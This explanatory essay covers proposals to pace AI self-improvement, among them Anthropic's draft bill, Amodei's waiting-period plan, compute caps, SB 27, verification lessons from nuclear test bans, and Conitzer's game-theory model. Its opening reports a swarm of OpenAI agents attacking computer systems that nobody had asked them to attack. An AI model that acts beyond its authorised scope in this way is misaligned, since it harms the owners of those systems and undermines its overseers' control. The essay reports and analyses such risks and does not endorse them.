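That summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in what became known as the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes one response, a separate bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models. In August a Democratic congressman, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). But this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by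 then lapses. Democrats will control both houses of the next one, according to the technology newsletter *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

Anthropic had meanwhile been showing members of Congress its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes it. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such danger within 72 hours, and the companies they evaluate could pay them. According to BagheeraAltered's *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (2026), a federal judge would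 make the final decision to halt a model.

A statutory test of imminent danger is poorly suited to a self-amplifying loop because it runs into Collingridge's dilemma, in which a technology's harms become clear only once it is hard to control. A judge can see what will happen, and roughly when, if a model is about to help somebody make a weapon. But when a model is speeding up research, each round adds a little, and the danger may become imminent only after many rounds, when stopping is much harder.

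Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. Anthony Cimino, the head of Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft left out things the company wanted. He said some ideas about slowing AI were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Anthropic then promised to revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

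The White House has so far preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed its Accord on Super Intelligence, whose commitments include internal controls, independent audits and oversight by company boards (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The government was considering whether to give the commitments legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

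### Waiting before each new model

The idea of slowing self-improvement itself gained ground with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that employees of leading AI companies published on 28 July. It had 1,134 signatures at first and later 1,171, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but left open when to use them. They argued that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

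Dario Amodei took up the phrase. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued in September that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Current models can, so an extra year or two would be valuable. In November came a plan for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", but would have the law do five things:

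1. require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally;
2. require tests by the government or by testers it licenses;
3. place outside evaluators inside companies, with roughly the access of employees;
4. make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a much more capable model may help improve later ones;
5. let the government block training or use when a model's abilities have outgrown its safeguards.

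Amodei calls the wait a control rod for the automation loop, but a control rod lowers k and can bring it below 1, whereas a wait mainly lengthens the time between rounds. How much the wait slows research depends on how far the previous model lags behind the new one. If new models' usefulness for research doubles every six months, a two-month-old model is still 79 per cent as useful as the newest one. If it doubles every month, the older model is only 25 per cent as useful, so the wait slows research much more.

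Several forecasts suggest how long such rules would delay AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, examined the waiting period. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, examined a cap on the share of a company's computing power that may go into making AI more capable.

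| Rule | What it would delay | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60 to 90 days' wait | Automation of nearly all office work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 60 days' wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 15 per cent cap on computing power for capabilities | The intelligence explosion | About a year |

The agreement between the rows is weak evidence, because Gould and Bostock used a model built by the AI Futures Project, to which Lifland, Larsen and Dean belong. Still, the order makes sense. In an example from Larsen and Dean, a company uses 64 per cent of its computing power to make AI more capable. A cap of 15 per cent would take away three-quarters of that, whereas a wait would take away only the newest model.

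In early December a California state senator, Josh Becker, introduced SB 27, a bill that combines the two approaches. From April 2027 it would cap the share of computing power that the biggest developers may spend on frontier research, and make them wait before using a new model to automate that research. The bill does not yet specify the cap or the length of the wait. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who advised one of the bill's sponsors, think it might provide about a year of extra time if everything goes well.

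Britain wants an international agreement first. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI, in a statement titled *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. The G20 works by consensus and its declarations do not bind members, so the compact would probably resemble the Beijing statement, but signed by governments instead of scientists.

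### Too little, too late, or too convenient?

Many people who want AI to slow down think Amodei's plan is far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down doesn't help and the driver has to stop. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude would take AI to a critical level. Even if nothing happened during the waits, six waits of 60 days would add less than a year, and six of the 14-day waits that Anthropic has adopted would add 84 days.

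The disagreement is largely about how long it will take to make very capable AI safe. Amodei thinks a year or two of extra work could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks many years are necessary, and would pause AI research as soon as possible, then try to negotiate a slowdown with China. A computing cap might provide nearly as much time as Amodei thinks would help, but none of the rules in the table would provide close to the many years Lifland thinks are necessary.

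David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Anthropic's October draft gives this objection some support, because it would have let companies pay their own evaluators and overridden some state laws. But the November plan applies only to companies at or near the frontier, as Parekh notes, so a start-up would not have to wait. The leading company would lose the most by waiting, since it would be leaving the best new model idle. Amodei, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm.

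Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back a product, so an agreement among AI companies to slow down could be illegal. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown was such an agreement, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. The biologists who paused their research in 1974 did not face this problem because they had no products to sell. A law requiring every company to wait would avoid it, because the companies would not need to make an agreement.

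Rivals abroad are harder to deal with. Parekh reports Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. That lead is long enough for a four-month delay but not for one of several years. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reply in *How to pace the US frontier* that an American slowdown would leave Chinese companies less to copy, since they learn partly by training on the output of American models and may steal American methods too. This would reduce the effect of a delay on the lead but not remove it, because Chinese companies also do their own research.

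A long slowdown therefore seems to need China's agreement. In early October, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026), although the two countries had just taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Neither country would accept a limit for long unless it could check that the other was keeping to it.

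### What an inspector could see

Large training runs are hard to hide. A run of 10²⁵ operations, the size above which SB 27 would apply, would take a single H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, about 290,000 days. A company could do it in a month with 10,000 of them, which would draw about as much electricity as a small town and release it all as heat. Only a few factories can make such chips, so inspectors could also count the chips as they leave.

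| What inspectors look for | How they could observe it | How somebody could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factory and sales records, visits to data centres | Smuggling, or renting chips in another country |
| Power | Meters, satellite pictures of cooling equipment | By claiming that the chips serve customers |
| A large training run | Computer logs, thousands of chips working together for weeks | Splitting it up, or calling it something else |
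| A better algorithm | Reading research code, questioning staff | In a short file, or in somebody's head |

A company's power use and chips show how much computing it does but not what the computing is for, because the same machines can train a model, answer customers' questions, or run thousands of AIs doing research. Larsen and Dean therefore propose that companies report how they divide their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. The auditor would need access to the logs and have to judge, for instance, whether an experiment counts as safety research. Amodei's embedded evaluators could do the same job.

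A waiting period is even harder to check. Under SB 27, a company could keep testing its new model during the wait and use it for safety work. An engineer assigned to test the model could ask it how to train the next one and remember the answer. This would not be visible from outside the building. An evaluator who read the logs might notice the question, but would have to pick it out from a very large number of legitimate ones.

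Better algorithms also weaken any limit based on the size of training runs. At the rates of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues cite, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take fewer than 10²⁵ in one to two years, too few for the rule to apply. Lifland and colleagues think this is already a problem for SB 27. A company could train a new model just below the limit and use it immediately, and that model would probably outperform the larger, older models that the law allows. They recommend removing or revising the exemption for small models.

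An inspector who watched only large training runs would also miss the experiments that lead to better algorithms, which can take up most of a company's research computing.

Pachocki has instead proposed a limit on perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text, which is the task it learns from. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between ten equally likely words. Better algorithms and more computing power both lower perplexity, so the limit would cover improvements from either. Developers would promise not to go below a certain value until they understood their models better.

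*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that a limit on perplexity is easy to cheat. A company could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text badly and so stay within the limit. Pachocki acknowledges that the measure also misses improvements made after pretraining, and that figures from different companies are hard to compare.

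### The nuclear test ban as a precedent

Negotiators faced a similar problem with nuclear tests. In the early 1960s, countries could detect an explosion in the atmosphere from far away, but could not always tell a small underground one from an earthquake. The United States wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered at most three. They could not agree, so the treaty they signed with Britain in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

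The Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced fallout but did not stop nuclear weapons from improving. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after signing it than before, nearly all of them underground. A treaty that banned only very large training runs might likewise fail to stop AI from improving, since companies would move their effort into smaller experiments.

Verification of limits on nuclear testing did improve. A 1974 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but it came into force only in 1990, after the two countries agreed on better ways to measure explosions. The comprehensive test ban of 1996 has a worldwide network of sensors, which detected North Korea's first test in 2006 even though it was smaller than a kiloton. That treaty is still not in force because several countries that must ratify it,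 including the United States and China, have not.

AI negotiators would start from a worse position than those who negotiated limits on nuclear tests. Seismometers can detect a nuclear test from thousands of miles away, but checking how a company uses its chips requires someone inside the company. A country that gave up nuclear tests lost little else, whereas the chips that could train a forbidden model earn money every day doing permitted work, so a treaty is unlikely to remove them. The 1974 treaty also took sixteen years to enter into force, which would be far too long for a self-improvement cycle that repeats every few months.

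### Conitzer's game

Whether two sides need inspectors depends on what each would do if it trusted the other. People often describe the race to self-improving AI as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither did. Conitzer tests this with a simple game in which two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement (RSI). Starting it brings a player a benefit of 1, but each RSI process also does expected damage of r to both players, including one who held back.

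If both start and the risks add up, each player gets 1 − 2r. If only one starts, that player gets 1 − r and the other gets −r. If neither starts, both get 0. When r is 3/4, the payoffs are as follows, with player A's listed first.

| | B starts | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A starts** | −1/2, −1/2 | 1/4, −3/4 |
| **A holds back** | −3/4, 1/4 | 0, 0 |

If B starts, A loses 1/2 by starting too and 3/4 by holding back. If B holds back, A gains 1/4 by starting and nothing by holding back. So A starts either way. B reasons the same way, which makes this a true Prisoner's Dilemma in which both lose 1/2, though they would have lost nothing if both had held back.

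The dilemma exists only when r is between 1/2 and 1, where starting RSI benefits the player who does it but leaves the two players worse off in total. When r is 1/4, both players start and each gains 1/2, so neither wants a treaty. When r is 3/2, a player who starts alone loses 1/2, and one who joins the other loses 2 instead of 3/2. Each therefore holds back whatever the other does, and neither needs a treaty.

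Conitzer then supposes that the risks do not add up at all. Perhaps RSI always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which, so that a second process makes things no worse. If both start, each now gets 1 − r instead of 1 − 2r. With r at 3/2, the table becomes:

| | B starts | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A starts** | −1/2, −1/2 | −1/2, −3/2 |
| **A holds back** | −3/2, −1/2 | 0, 0 |

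A now prefers to hold back if B does, but to start if B starts, because the damage will then come anyway and A may as well have the benefit. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt. Conitzer compares it to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if the other didn't, but if one does, the other gains nothing by sitting in the dark. They may have formed the habit when only small, harmless candles were sold, much as AI companies grew used to racing when their models were weak.

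The truth probably lies between these extremes, as Conitzer says. If a second process adds half as much risk as the first, for example, the total damage when both start is 1.5r. The dilemma then applies when r is between 2/3 and 1, and the Stag Hunt applies when r is between 1 and 2.

| Risk added by a second process | Both start and gain | Prisoner's Dilemma | Each holds back if sure the other will | Each holds back regardless |
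|---|---|---|---|---|
| As much as the first | r below 1/2 | 1/2 to 1 | Never | Above 1 |
| Half as much | r below 2/3 | 2/3 to 1 | 1 to 2 | Above 2 |
| None | r below 1 | Never | Above 1 | Never |

A treaty can help in both of the middle columns, but it has to do something different in each. In the Stag Hunt neither side wants to cheat, so the treaty only has to make each side confident enough in the other. Suppose r is 3/2, a second process adds no risk, and A thinks B will hold back with probability q. If A starts, it loses 1/2 for certain. If A holds back, it loses 3/2 only when B starts, an average of 3/2 × (1 − q), so holding back is better when q is above 2/3. In general q has to exceed 1/r, so the more dangerous the two sides believe RSI to be, the less they have to trust each other. If r is 3, any chance above one in three that B will hold back is enough.

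More players make this harder. With r at 3/2 and five companies, each company must be at least two-thirds sure that all four others will hold back. If it is 90 per cent sure of each one separately, it is only about 66 per cent sure of all four, slightly below the two-thirds it needs.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, confidence makes things worse, because a side that is sure the other will hold back gains 1/4 by cheating. The treaty therefore needs inspectors who can catch a cheater in time for the other side to respond. Suppose they do so with probability p, and the other side then starts RSI too. The cheater gets 1/4 if nobody notices and −1/2 if somebody does:

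1/4 × (1 − p) − 1/2 × p = 1/4 − 3p/4

This is negative when p is greater than 1/3. The threat is credible because a player whose rival has started loses less by starting too. If r is only 0.6, inspectors have to catch two out of three cheaters. They could plausibly catch that share of the largest secret training runs, but probably not of secret improvements to an algorithm.

A law can solve the dilemma between companies more easily than a treaty can solve it between countries, because a government can also fine companies that cheat. If the fine were 1, equal to the whole benefit of RSI, catching one cheater in seven would be enough to deter cheating when r is 3/4.

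The game assumes that both players agree on r, but governments may not. Most people at the meeting Conitzer attended in October thought r was far above 3/2. If one government shares that view and the other puts r at 1/4, the second will start RSI whatever its rival does, and will see no reason to sign a treaty against it. Inspectors cannot settle that disagreement, so the first government would have to persuade the other with evidence about the risks, or offer it something worth more than the benefit it expects from RSI.
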